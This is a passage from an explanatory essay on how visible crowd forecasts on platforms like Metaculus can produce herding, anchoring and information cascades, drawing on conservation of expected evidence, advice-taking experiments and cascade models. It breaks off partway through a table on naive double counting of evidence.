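# Herding and Anchoring on Visible Forecasts: How Seeing Other People's Numbers Can Make Revisions Correlated and Predictable

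## What a visible forecast is, and when a revision counts as predictable

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities for future events from many people, combine them into one number, and show it to visitors. People therefore often see the crowd's forecast before adding their own.

Suppose a forecaster is leaning toward 20% on a question when she sees a community median of 10%. She decides that the crowd probably knows something and enters 12%. Over the next month a thousand more people answer, and the median is still near 10%. The published figures don't show whether these people each worked out a number alone or adjusted toward the median. If they worked alone, their answers provide quite a lot of information. But if most of them began near 20% and moved down toward the displayed median, their answers largely repeat the first few dozen, and anyone who treats them as a thousand separate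 judgments will trust the median too much.

Her 20% is her *independent impression*, the forecast she would give from her own reasoning. Her 12% is her *all-things-considered view*, which takes other people's opinions into account. *Herding* is moving from the first toward the second, for any reason. It can be sensible, because the crowd may have *private information*, meaning evidence or analysis that she lacks. *Anchoring* is only the part of that move that goes beyond what the information in the visible number justifies.

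### From many forecasts to one number

On Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, the *community prediction* on a yes-or-no question is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The site takes each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the one at rank $n$ a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. With 100 forecasters on a question, the newest 13 forecasts carry slightly more than half of the total weight. So 13 people who revise to the same new number can move the community prediction to that number even if the other 87 don't revise, whereas moving an unweighted median this way would take 51 people.

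This makes the community prediction respond fairly quickly on a busy question and slowly on a neglected one, because it depends on people returning to update their forecasts. Metaculus now partly addresses this by automatically withdrawing a forecast, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless its owner reaffirms it. But withdrawals can move the community prediction even when nobody has changed their mind and nothing has happened in the world, as an example in the platform's documentation shows. Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%.

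Metaculus also hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, because the earliest forecasts might bias later ones. Users can keep it hidden through their settings. Forecasters can also influence each other through comments, where Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes them sharing their reasoning and learning from each other. Moving to 10% after reading a good argument for it is quite different from moving there after seeing only the number.

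### The average of tomorrow's forecasts

To call a revision predictable, we need to know what an unpredictable one would look like. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 20%. A report will come out next week, and she thinks it has a 25% chance of raising her forecast to 50% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 10%. The average of her possible later forecasts is

$$0.25 \times 50\% + 0.75 \times 10\% = 20\%,$$

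which is what she says now. If the average had come out at 25%, she would already have had reason to say 25%.

This is *conservation of expected evidence*, a name that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Textbooks know it as the law of total expectation. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$ that may or may not turn up,

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E).$$

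The left side is today's probability. The right side is the average of the two probabilities she could hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of each. So a large chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a small chance of strong evidence in the other.

Apply the rule day after day and the forecasts form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value:

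$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at } t\,] = p_t.$$

A coherent forecaster's past revisions, then, don't help predict the average size or direction of her next one. But this rule applies only to the average, so one direction can still be more likely than the other. The forecaster at 20% has a three-in-four chance of being lower next week, and she can know this today without having any reason to change her number.

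### Why a steady decline proves nothing

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed that the forecast on a Metaculus question had fallen almost every day and compared it to a stock. If a stock fell for twenty days in a row, someone should have bet against it around day ten, and the bets would have stopped the decline.

A reader replied with a die. Roll a ten-sided die once a day and ask whether it will show a 0 within ten days. With $n$ rolls left the probability is $1 - 0.9^n$, so the question starts at about 65%. If no 0 appears, it goes to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%. The decline is perfectly steady and every number in it is correct. On the first day there is a 10% chance of a jump of 34.9 points, to certainty, and a 90% chance of a slip of 3.9 points. Each chance multiplied by its move comes to about 3.5 points, so the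 two cancel. The same holds on every later day:

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (1 - 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 1 - 0.9^{\,n}.$$

About 35% of runs never show a 0, and each of those produces a chart that falls ten days in a row. Someone who collected charts only for events that failed to happen would see only charts like these. Stocks can also move steadily in one direction. A commenter on the same post gives the example of a company that bids $200 a share for another trading at $100. The target's price may jump to around $170 and then rise gradually toward $200 as the risk of the deal collapsing shrinks.

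Any question of the form "will this happen by that date?" partly resembles the die example. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that lopsided paths are common well beyond questions with deadlines. His example is the French presidential election as of January 2022, when Emmanuel Macron was a 60% favorite. A forecaster at 60% thinks Macron will probably win, so she should also expect the next piece of news to favor him. If it does, she might move to 63%, and if it doesn't, she might drop to 54%.

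The general point is right, though the example overstates it a little. Those two moves balance only if the good news has a two-in-three chance, which requires news that is favorable 70% of the time if Macron is going to win and still about 62% of the time if he is going to lose. Good news is therefore likelier than bad mostly because of the kind of news it is, and only slightly because he is ahead. A clue that points to the true winner 55% of the time, whoever that is, would favor Macron only 51% of the time. Many such clues do add up, since a forecaster at 60% expects to finish at 100% six times in ten, but they would be unlikely to produce a long unbroken run of small rises. Such a run would suggest either lopsided news, as with the die, or a forecaster who moves too slowly, and the chart alone isn't enough to tell which.

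A track record over many questions can help show whether a forecaster updates too little. Lewis proposes checking calibration, which means that events a forecaster puts at 80% should happen about 80% of the time. If someone's first forecasts pass this test but their later forecasts on the same questions grow more and more underconfident, they are probably updating too little. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to derive a different check. A forecaster's movement is the sum of her squared revisions, and her uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a coherent reasoner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how to test this on a set of belief streams by subtracting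 the fall in uncertainty from the movement in each and checking whether the average difference is zero. Someone who goes from 80% to 10% in many small steps accumulates much less squared movement than someone who jumps, so habitually slow updating shows up as too little movement.

Movement and the reduction in uncertainty have to be compared on average over many streams. The die starts with an uncertainty of 0.227, and a run with no 0 removes all of it with a total movement of only 0.046, so that run looks sluggish on its own. Runs that contain a 0 have enough extra movement, on average, to make up the difference.

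The rule that a forecast should have no expected change applies to probabilities and means, so forecasts stated in other ways can drift predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a forecaster at 20% has a 25% chance of moving to 50% and a 75% chance of moving to 10%. Her probability has no expected change, but her log-odds fall on average. Median dates, which platforms usually report for "when will it happen?" questions, can also drift. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in each coming year. Its mean date is ten years away and its median date is seven. If a year passes without the event, which is 90% likely, both dates move back by a year. If the event does happen that year, the mean date comes forward by nine years and the median by six. The mean therefore has no expected change, while the median moves later by an average of 0.3 years each year.

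The same care applies to people who feel that the crowd keeps moving toward their view. Lewis reports Yudkowsky's complaint about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and answers with an example of ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd drifts up toward the bold forecaster. He still has a worse Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, at 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, because he loses more on the single miss than he gains on the other nine questions.

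### Stickiness, momentum, drift and correlation

Suppose a community prediction stands at 10% and news arrives that warrants 30%. If the prediction moves only to 14%, it has shown *stickiness*, meaning it did not immediately move as far as the evidence warranted. To establish this, we need an independent estimate of what the evidence warranted, and getting one is the hard part in practice.

*Momentum* means that successive revisions correlate positively, so a rise tends to precede another rise. It is easier to check because it requires only the record of the forecast itself. The die forecast has no momentum, so even after a day on which the probability fell, the expected change on the next day is zero.

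*Predictable drift* is movement whose average direction someone could have foreseen from information already available. As the die example shows, that average must include the rare large moves as well as the common small ones. Momentum is one source of such drift, but there are others. For example, if a platform's users routinely start too high on dramatic events, their forecasts will tend to sink, and someone could predict this from the question's topic before anyone has revised a forecast.

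*Correlated revisions* are changes that many forecasters make in the same direction at about the same time. They can occur without herding. If a thousand people read the same election result one morning and all revise fully right away, as they should, their revisions will be correlated but the aggregate forecast will have no momentum.

### One reasoner and a crowd

Conservation of expected evidence applies to a single coherent reasoner with a single body of evidence. An *aggregate*, meaning any one number made from many forecasts, isn't based on a single body of evidence, so it can drift predictably even when no contributor makes a mistake.

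Suppose an event starts at 50%, and each of a thousand people privately receives a separate clue that is right 60% of the time. If the event is going to happen, about 600 of them will say 60% and about 400 will say 40%, for a mean of about 52%. If it isn't, the mean will be about 48%. Anyone who sees the 52% and knows how it came about can be practically certain that the event will happen, and can predict that the mean will move toward 100% once people compare clues. The revision is predictable even though each person has used their own evidence correctly and nobody has herded. Showing people the mean could help if they read it as a count of clues. If they treat it as one more opinion and move toward 52%, it does harm, because the people who had said 60% now say less than their own clue supports.

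Allen, Morris and Shin formalize this in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*. They show that in a market of short-lived, risk-averse traders, today's average expectation of tomorrow's average expectation of the final price can differ from today's average expectation of that price, even though every trader is rational. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) find pervasive sluggishness in the expectations that professional forecasters and other groups report in surveys, and argue that models of imperfect information can explain it.

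An average can also drift without herding when forecasters neglect to update their old forecasts. Alexander guessed that many people had said 80% early on in the falling Metaculus question, that events had soon made 10% the right answer, and that a few newcomers a day were pulling down an average full of stale forecasts. This explanation works for a mean, but a weighted median of forecasts clustered at 80% and 10% would stay at 80% and then drop all at once. For the median to slide gradually, opinions must be spread out in between, as they usually are.

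### The argument to be tested

The case that visible forecasts make later revisions predictable has four premises:

1. People move their forecasts toward numbers they can see.
2. They move further than the information in those numbers warrants, or they count the same information twice.
3. The aggregate therefore lags behind the evidence.
4. It later catches up, in a direction that someone could have foreseen.

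Shifting toward visible forecasts can be reasonable. A forecaster who knows little about a subject should move most of the way to a good crowd's median, and the aggregate loses little if she does. So showing that people shift toward visible numbers doesn't establish that the aggregate gets worse or that its path becomes predictable.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Double counting is the clearest way it could be true. Suppose a public report justifies moving from 50% to 25%, and the crowd has read it and moved. A newcomer reads the report and reaches 25%, then sees the crowd at 25%, treats that as a second report of equal strength, and moves to 10%. The evidence supports only 25%, but the median that the next visitor sees will include her 10%.

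That example also shows that the third premise does not follow from the second, because the crowd overshoots. An aggregate that overshoots and then comes back shows the opposite of momentum. The aggregate lags only if forecasters give too much weight to what people believed before the news, so that each forecaster who has understood the news still reports a number too close to the old median. The size of the lag then determines how strongly one revision predicts the next.

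The fourth premise is that the crowd eventually catches up. For that to happen, new evidence must keep arriving or forecasters must keep returning, and the question must stay open long enough for either to matter. An aggregate that settles on a wrong number and stays there until the question resolves misinforms its readers, but it shows no momentum.

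## Anchoring: how far a number already seen pulls an estimate

A number can pull an estimate even when it contains no information. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

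The largest replication, *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), better known as Many Labs, tested 6,344 people in 36 samples, using different questions and no wheel. Participants were given a number that was clearly too high or too low before estimating each of four quantities: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The anchoring effect was statistically significant in every sample on all four questions. The gap between the high and low groups ranged from 1.17 standard deviations for the distance to 2.42 for the births. These effects are very large for psychology. In the same project, having already paid for a ticket raised people's willingness to use it by 0.27 standard deviations.

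The spread across those four questions suggests that anchoring has no single size. In a commentary on the project, *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer urge researchers to use several versions of their materials to get more realistic estimates of an effect. Many Labs also tested something different from the wheel. Its participants read the number in a question and might reasonably have taken it as a hint from the experimenter. So Many Labs is strong evidence that people move toward numbers they are given, but weaker evidence that they do so when they know the number is random.

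### Two explanations of the pull

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the number they have seen, move toward something more plausible, and stop too early. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students had time for only a few multiplications and then had to extrapolate. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little, and the group with the smaller partial product ended further below it.

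The other main explanation is selective recall. To decide whether African countries' share of UN membership is above or below 65%, you have to consider whether it could be 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit a high figure. You then make your estimate from a lopsided sample of what you know. This explanation fits somewhat better with the finding that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect, since people who had only stopped adjusting too early should have kept going when they were paid to be accurate. But perhaps they didn't realize they had stopped early. Both processes could also operate at once.

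If anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment, a forecaster who sees a community prediction of 10% still has her own evidence intact and could correct herself by adjusting further. If it comes from selective recall, seeing the 10% has already brought to mind reasons why the event won't happen. Asking for her independent view afterwards won't undo this, because she may sincerely report 15% when she would have said 30% without seeing the crowd's prediction.

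### How much weight a number deserves

A simple way to describe the pull is as a weighted average:

$$\text{answer} = a \times \text{seen number} + (1 - a) \times \text{own estimate}.$$

Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is 30%, she sees 10%, and she gives the number she saw a weight $a$ of 0.4. She will answer 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

We can apply this roughly to the wheel. The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, which gives a weight of 20/55, or about 0.36. The same arithmetic implies that both groups' median answer would have been about 34% without the wheel. The starting numbers were random and should have had no weight, so the whole 0.36 is anchoring.

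A community prediction deserves some weight because it reflects other people's evidence. If $a^*$ is the weight its information justifies, anchoring is the excess, $a - a^*$. If the 10% in the example deserves a weight of 0.25, the forecaster should have said 25%, and anchoring accounts for three points of her move. If it deserves 0.6, she should have said 18%, and she has moved too little. We can't tell which is the case from her 22% alone.

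To measure $a^*$, we need many questions with known outcomes and a record of what people thought before they saw the crowd. For question $i$, let $x_i$ be the forecaster's own estimate, $c_i$ the number she then sees, and $y_i$ the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The single weight that would have given her the lowest total squared error is

$$a^* = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)(c_i - x_i)}{\sum_i (c_i - x_i)^2}.$$

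Replacing the outcomes $y_i$ with her final answers gives the weight she actually used. If that weight is larger than the one calculated from the outcomes, her final answers tend to err toward the crowd. In practice, $x_i$ is hard to get, because a platform that shows everyone its median has no record of what they would have said without it.

In the simplest case, where the two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weights depend only on how accurate the estimates are. If a person and an adviser are equally accurate, each estimate should get a weight of 0.5. The average of $n$ such advisers should get $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.8 for four advisers. The average of a real crowd should get less weight than this formula implies if its members share the same mistakes.

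The weighted average also can't represent the pooling of separate clues. In the earlier example of a thousand people, two 60% clues together justify an estimate of about 69%, but any weighted average of 60% and 60% is 60%.

### What people do with other people's estimates

Psychologists have measured $a$ directly in advice-taking experiments, where people write down an estimate, see someone else's, and then revise. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them an estimate drawn at random from those of earlier students, and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The average weight on the advice was 0.27. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight on each trial. These weights averaged 0.44, which isn't quite the same as the single best weight across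 all trials. But the advisers were slightly more accurate than the people they advised, so a weight of about a half would have been reasonable, and 0.27 is too low by either standard.

The advice still cut the average error from 56 years to 45, and Yaniv calculated that adding the missing 0.17 to the weight everyone gave it would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%. So giving a number too little weight can be a real bias and still reduce accuracy only slightly.

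In Yaniv's third experiment, the computer made up each adviser's estimate by shifting the student's own answer up or down by a fixed number of years. By design, half of the estimates were shifted toward the correct answer and half away from it, so the advice deserved a weight close to zero. The students, who didn't know this, gave it an average weight of about 0.3, and their accuracy barely changed.

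People in the same series of experiments gave similar weight to real and invented advice, which was too little for the real advice and too much for the invented advice. The second mistake was understandable, because they believed the invented estimates came from other students. The results suggest that people who can't tell how good a number is will move about a third of the way toward it, whether the number is good or bad.

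Other studies find that people underweight advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, report that the average weight on advice in Yaniv and Kleinberger's first study was 0.29. Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, they found an average weight of 0.39. It was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested high-quality advice.

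The high-quality group is the closest to a community prediction, because some of its experiments presented the advice as an average of earlier participants' answers. Even there, the weight of 0.48 is probably too low, since an average of many people's answers usually deserves more than half the weight. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight of them. If everyone were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the justified weights would be 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89.

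These results count against the claim that visible numbers always pull estimates too far, but they should be applied to forecasting platforms with some caution. In six experiments, Milyavsky and Gvili, in *Advice taking vs. combining opinions*, found that people give others' estimates more weight when these are framed as advice, which a platform's median usually isn't. But Bailey and colleagues found that people rely more on neutral advisers when the quantity is subjective or uncertain, as most forecasts are.

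The order of events may matter more. In advice experiments, people give their own estimate before they see the advice, whereas in the wheel experiment they saw the number first. Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If selective recall also causes anchoring, people may think of reasons for whichever number comes first and then have trouble moving away from it. A forecaster who writes down 30% before looking at the crowd's forecast might move too little toward it, but she might move too much if she looks first.

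The same average weight can also come from very different behavior. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and classified each choice as ignoring the advice, adopting it completely or compromising. Compromising was the most common overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare. The mix of these choices matters for a platform that reports medians. Suppose everyone's own estimate is 30% and the visible number is 10%. If everyone gives the visible number a weight of 0.3, the new median is 24%. If 70% of people ignore it and 30% adopt it, the average weight is still 0.3 but the median stays at 30%.

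### When the answer format moves the estimate

People's estimates can also shift a great deal when they haven't been shown a forecast. The researchers who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected estimates of risks to humanity from experts and skilled forecasters, also surveyed the public. When asked for a percentage, the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with their probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a fair coin lands tails and a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

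The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format. Someone who types a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, while someone who fills in an X can easily add zeros. The examples may also have helped people who had little sense of what very small probabilities mean. The new median was fifty times lower than the lightning figure, so people weren't simply averaging their own estimates with it. It isn't clear which median is closer to what the public believes, or whether most respondents had a settled belief at all.

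Klein and colleagues replicated a milder version of this effect. They asked people how much television they watch each day, with answer options that started at either "up to half an hour" or "up to two and a half hours". More people reported watching over two and a half hours when they saw the higher set of options, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

This is anchoring on a scale, and its effects differ from those of anchoring on a peer's forecast. A scale can push everyone in the same direction even if they never see each other's answers, so collecting more answers won't remove the error. But as long as the format stays the same, the error is no reason to expect the aggregate to drift. If a survey changes its format between rounds, the median may jump even though nobody has learned anything.

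Specialists may be less susceptible to anchoring. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and the skilled forecasters were more fluent with probabilities. This is a guess, though it fits Yaniv's finding that people who know more about a subject give less weight to the numbers they see.

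## Information cascades: when following others hides what people know

Anchoring is one person's mistake, but a crowd can lose information even when nobody makes a mistake. If several people before you have all made the same choice, it can be sensible to copy them even when your own evidence points the other way. The next person then can't learn anything about your evidence from your choice. If everyone after you reasons the same way, a thousand identical choices may reflect what only two or three people knew.

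Economists use *information cascade* to mean a run of people who each follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence, so that their choices add no information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients who refuse good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. LessWrong's *Information Cascades* defines the term more loosely, as people updating on other people's beliefs, which would include every forecaster who moves a little toward a community prediction. The narrower meaning is more useful here, because a forecaster who moves only part of the way still reveals some of what she knows.

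### How a cascade starts

Banerjee published one of the first cascade models in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published another that year. The simplest version has two equally likely possibilities, such as a new product succeeding or failing. People predict one or the other in turn, and they can see all the earlier predictions but not the evidence behind them. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the truth with probability $q > 1/2$. One person's signal being wrong doesn't make anyone else's more likely to be wrong. Everyone wants to be right, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own signal.

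1. The first person has only her own signal, so she predicts whatever it indicates.
2. The second person can infer her signal from her prediction. If his own signal agrees, he predicts the same thing. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he goes with his own. Either way, his prediction reveals his signal.
3. Suppose both predicted success. The third person now knows of two signals for success. If her own signal points to failure, it cancels one of them and leaves the other, so she still predicts success.
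4. The fourth person knows that the third would have predicted success whatever her signal was. He learns nothing from her prediction, so he is in exactly the position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

Bayes' rule gives the third person's probability of success when her own signal points to failure:

$$\frac{q^2(1-q)}{q^2(1-q) + (1-q)^2 q} = q.$$

If $q$ is 0.7, she thinks success is 70% likely in spite of her own evidence.

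If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third person starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins with the first pair (first and second, third and fourth, and so on) whose predictions match. Both members of a pair are right with probability $q^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-q)^2$, so the chance that a cascade is wrong is

$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}.$$

A cascade settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time when $q$, the chance that a person's private signal is correct, is 0.7, and about 31% of the time when $q$ is 0.6. Cascades start quickly. When $q$ is 0.7, the first two people start one 58% of the time, and one has started by the tenth prediction 99% of the time.

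The chance of a wrong cascade also depends on the rule for ties. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues use, people with balanced evidence toss a coin, and the chance rises to about 25% when $q$ is 0.7 and 37% when it is 0.6, because the second person's prediction no longer fully reveals his signal. If he is slightly overconfident and always trusts his own signal, his prediction does reveal it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that overconfidence can improve the decisions of everyone who comes later. In the advice-taking experiments, Yaniv's students lost some accuracy by giving other people's estimates too little weight, but in a sequence the same habit could help later people by making the earlier evidence clearer to them.

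### What the group loses

People in a cascade still do better than they would alone. When $q$ is 0.7, someone who relies on their own signal is wrong 30% of the time, while someone who follows a cascade is wrong 16% of the time. But they do worse than they would if everyone's evidence were pooled. Suppose 101 people have signals with a $q$ of 0.6. If they pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 2% of the time. If they predict in sequence, the cascade is wrong 31% of the time. With another thousand people, the majority would almost never be wrong, but the cascade would be no more accurate.

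The order in which people speak can decide what the group predicts. If the first two people have signals that point to success and the next fifty have signals that point to failure, everyone predicts success, but if two of those fifty had spoken first, everyone would have predicted failure.

Letting the best-informed person go first can make this worse. Suppose the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. The second person should defer to her even when his signal disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 84% if she had been no better informed than the rest. A public report that is only slightly more accurate than one person's signal has the same effect if it comes out before anyone has made a prediction. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court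 of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which reduced the senior judges' influence on the others.

### Why cascades break easily

The evidence behind a cascade stops growing once the cascade begins. Whether three people or three thousand have predicted success, their predictions amount to a net two signals for success, because the rest were copies or canceled out. If someone publishes one more signal, pointing to failure, the net evidence falls to one signal for success. The next person with a private signal for failure then has balanced evidence, follows her own signal, and breaks the cascade. This reversal would surprise anyone who had counted each prediction as an independent opinion.

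Even the possibility that the truth has changed can break a cascade. In an example from the same survey, after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 10% chance that the true state is redrawn at random. The new state matches the old one half the time, so the truth changes with a probability of only 5%. But the next person can no longer rely on the earlier choices and goes back to her own signal. As a result, the crowd switches sides a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the truth changes.

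A cascade makes the group less accurate, but it doesn't produce predictable drift. Someone who understands the model and sees a cascade for success gives success an 84% chance. That estimate stays at 84% until news arrives, and they have no reason to expect the news to raise or lower it on average.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Each subject privately saw one ball drawn from it, a signal that was right two times in three, and then publicly guessed the urn. Subjects guessed in turn and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 (73%) of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible.

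A run of identical guesses isn't always a cascade. People whose own signals agree with the majority would have made the same guess anyway, and some followers might have broken away if their evidence had been stronger. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked subjects about their beliefs as well as their choices, so they could separate people who were ignoring their own signals from people who merely agreed with the majority.

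Later work suggests that people follow others less than the model predicts. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) describes a meta-analysis by Weizsäcker of 13 experimental datasets, in which subjects followed their predecessors far less than they should have, judging by the payoffs that following actually earned. Those payoffs already reflect the predecessors' mistakes, so reasonable doubts about other people's accuracy can't fully explain the result. This result agrees with what Yaniv and Bailey found for advice, and it means that complete cascades are probably rarer than the theory implies.

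### What changes when people report probabilities

A probability can reveal how confident someone is, which a yes-or-no prediction hides. Suppose $q$ is 0.7 again, but people now report probabilities. The first person gets a signal for success and says 70%. The second also gets one and says 84%. The third gets a signal for failure and says 70%, and everyone can infer her signal from the drop. If people reason correctly and can see the latest report, that report always reflects all the evidence so far, so no cascade can start.

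People's forecasts reveal what they know only if the scale is fine enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who want to minimize their squared error and can say only 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone with a signal that is right 70% of the time does best by saying 50% whichever way it points, so her answer reveals nothing, and everyone after her also says 50%. Allowing five evenly spaced answers reduces the crowd's typical error from 50 percentage points to less than 20. But if the signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 evenly spaced answers are no better than three.

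On a platform that accepts only whole percentages, rounding hides only trivial evidence near 50% but can hide a lot near 0% or 100%. Suppose the visible forecast is 1% and a forecaster has a clue that is 1.4 times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. She should move to 1.4%, which rounds back to 1%. If twenty people each had a separate clue of this strength pointing the same way, each would still enter 1%, even though their combined evidence would justify 89%.

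A bigger problem is probably the effort of finding private information. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that if getting a signal takes even a little effort or money, people eventually stop bothering, and the crowd stops learning however fine the scale is. A forecaster who can already see a good median has less reason to spend an evening reading. In practice, people may be more diligent. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, describes an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which subjects had to pay for their signals. In theory, only the first subject should have paid and the rest should have copied her, but subjects bought more signals than the theory predicts.

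### Learning slowly from a noisy average

Visitors to a forecasting platform usually see a summary of the reports, so they can't infer each person's signal from the change between one report and the next. Vives models a similar situation. In each round, many people predict an unknown quantity. Each has a private signal and can see each earlier round's average prediction, with random noise added. On a real platform, the noise might come from careless answers or from changes in who is forecasting.

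Define precision as one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so that a more precise estimate has a smaller typical error. Let $\tau_\varepsilon$ be the precision of one person's signal and $\tau$ the precision of everything the published averages have revealed so far. The best weight for a person to put on their own signal is

$$a = \frac{\tau_\varepsilon}{\tau_\varepsilon + \tau}.$$

As the public information improves, people rightly give their own signals less weight, $a$, so the next average contains less of their private information, while the noise in it does not shrink. If people's errors are independent and the noise has precision $\tau_u$, the next average adds only $\tau_u a^2$ to the public precision. That is a quarter of $\tau_u$ when the public information is as precise as one person's signal ($a = 0.5$), and a hundredth of $\tau_u$ when it is nine times as precise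 ($a = 0.1$).

Once $\tau$ is large, each round adds roughly $\tau_u \tau_\varepsilon^2 / \tau^2$, which means that $\tau$ grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds, $n$. The typical error therefore shrinks as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^{1/3}}} = n^{-1/6}.$$

Vives (1993), in *How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?*, found the same rate for traders who learn from market prices. At this rate, halving the crowd's error takes 64 times as many rounds. It would take only four times as many if each round revealed an equal amount of new evidence. This is a long-run result, though, and a question that closes after two months may close before the rate applies, especially if there is little noise.

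Slow learning doesn't have to make revisions predictable either. In this model, the best estimate someone could make from the published averages is a martingale, so its next change is zero on average. The averages themselves aren't necessarily martingales. The result also may not hold when people see only aggregates, such as the total number who chose each option. Vives reports that Smith and Sørensen modeled this case and found that public beliefs need not be a martingale and that people's predictions of later beliefs show a kind of momentum.

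A summary also hides the order in which people answered. In the original cascade model, everyone knows that the third and later predictions are copies. In *Informative Imitation* (2026), people see only summary statistics of the last few choices, so someone who sees a herd can't tell how long it has lasted. Callander and Hörner imagine a town where a few locals know which restaurant is good and many tourists don't. A visitor who sees several people in one restaurant and a single diner in the other may do best to join the lone diner, who could be a local ignoring the crowd. If the locals are sufficiently better informed than the tourists, the majority is more likely to be wrong than right.

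### Counting the same evidence many times

In the models so far, people recognize when a report copies earlier ones, or at least allow for the possibility. Eyster and Rabin instead consider naive forecasters, who assume that each earlier report reflects only that person's own evidence and forget that the person had also seen the reports before it.

The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on this scale. Write $s_k$ for the log-odds that person $k$'s own signal supports. A naive person $t$ reports a probability $p_t$ given by

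$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = s_t + \sum_{k<t} 2^{\,t-1-k}\, s_k.$$

The third person counts the first person's signal twice, once from the first report and again from the second. The fourth person counts it four times and the fifth eight times. Suppose five people have signals that are right 70% of the time, and the first two point to success while the other three point to failure:

| Person | Own signal | Probability of success that all the signals so far justify | Naive forecast |
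|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Success | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | Failure | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | Failure | 50% | 97% |
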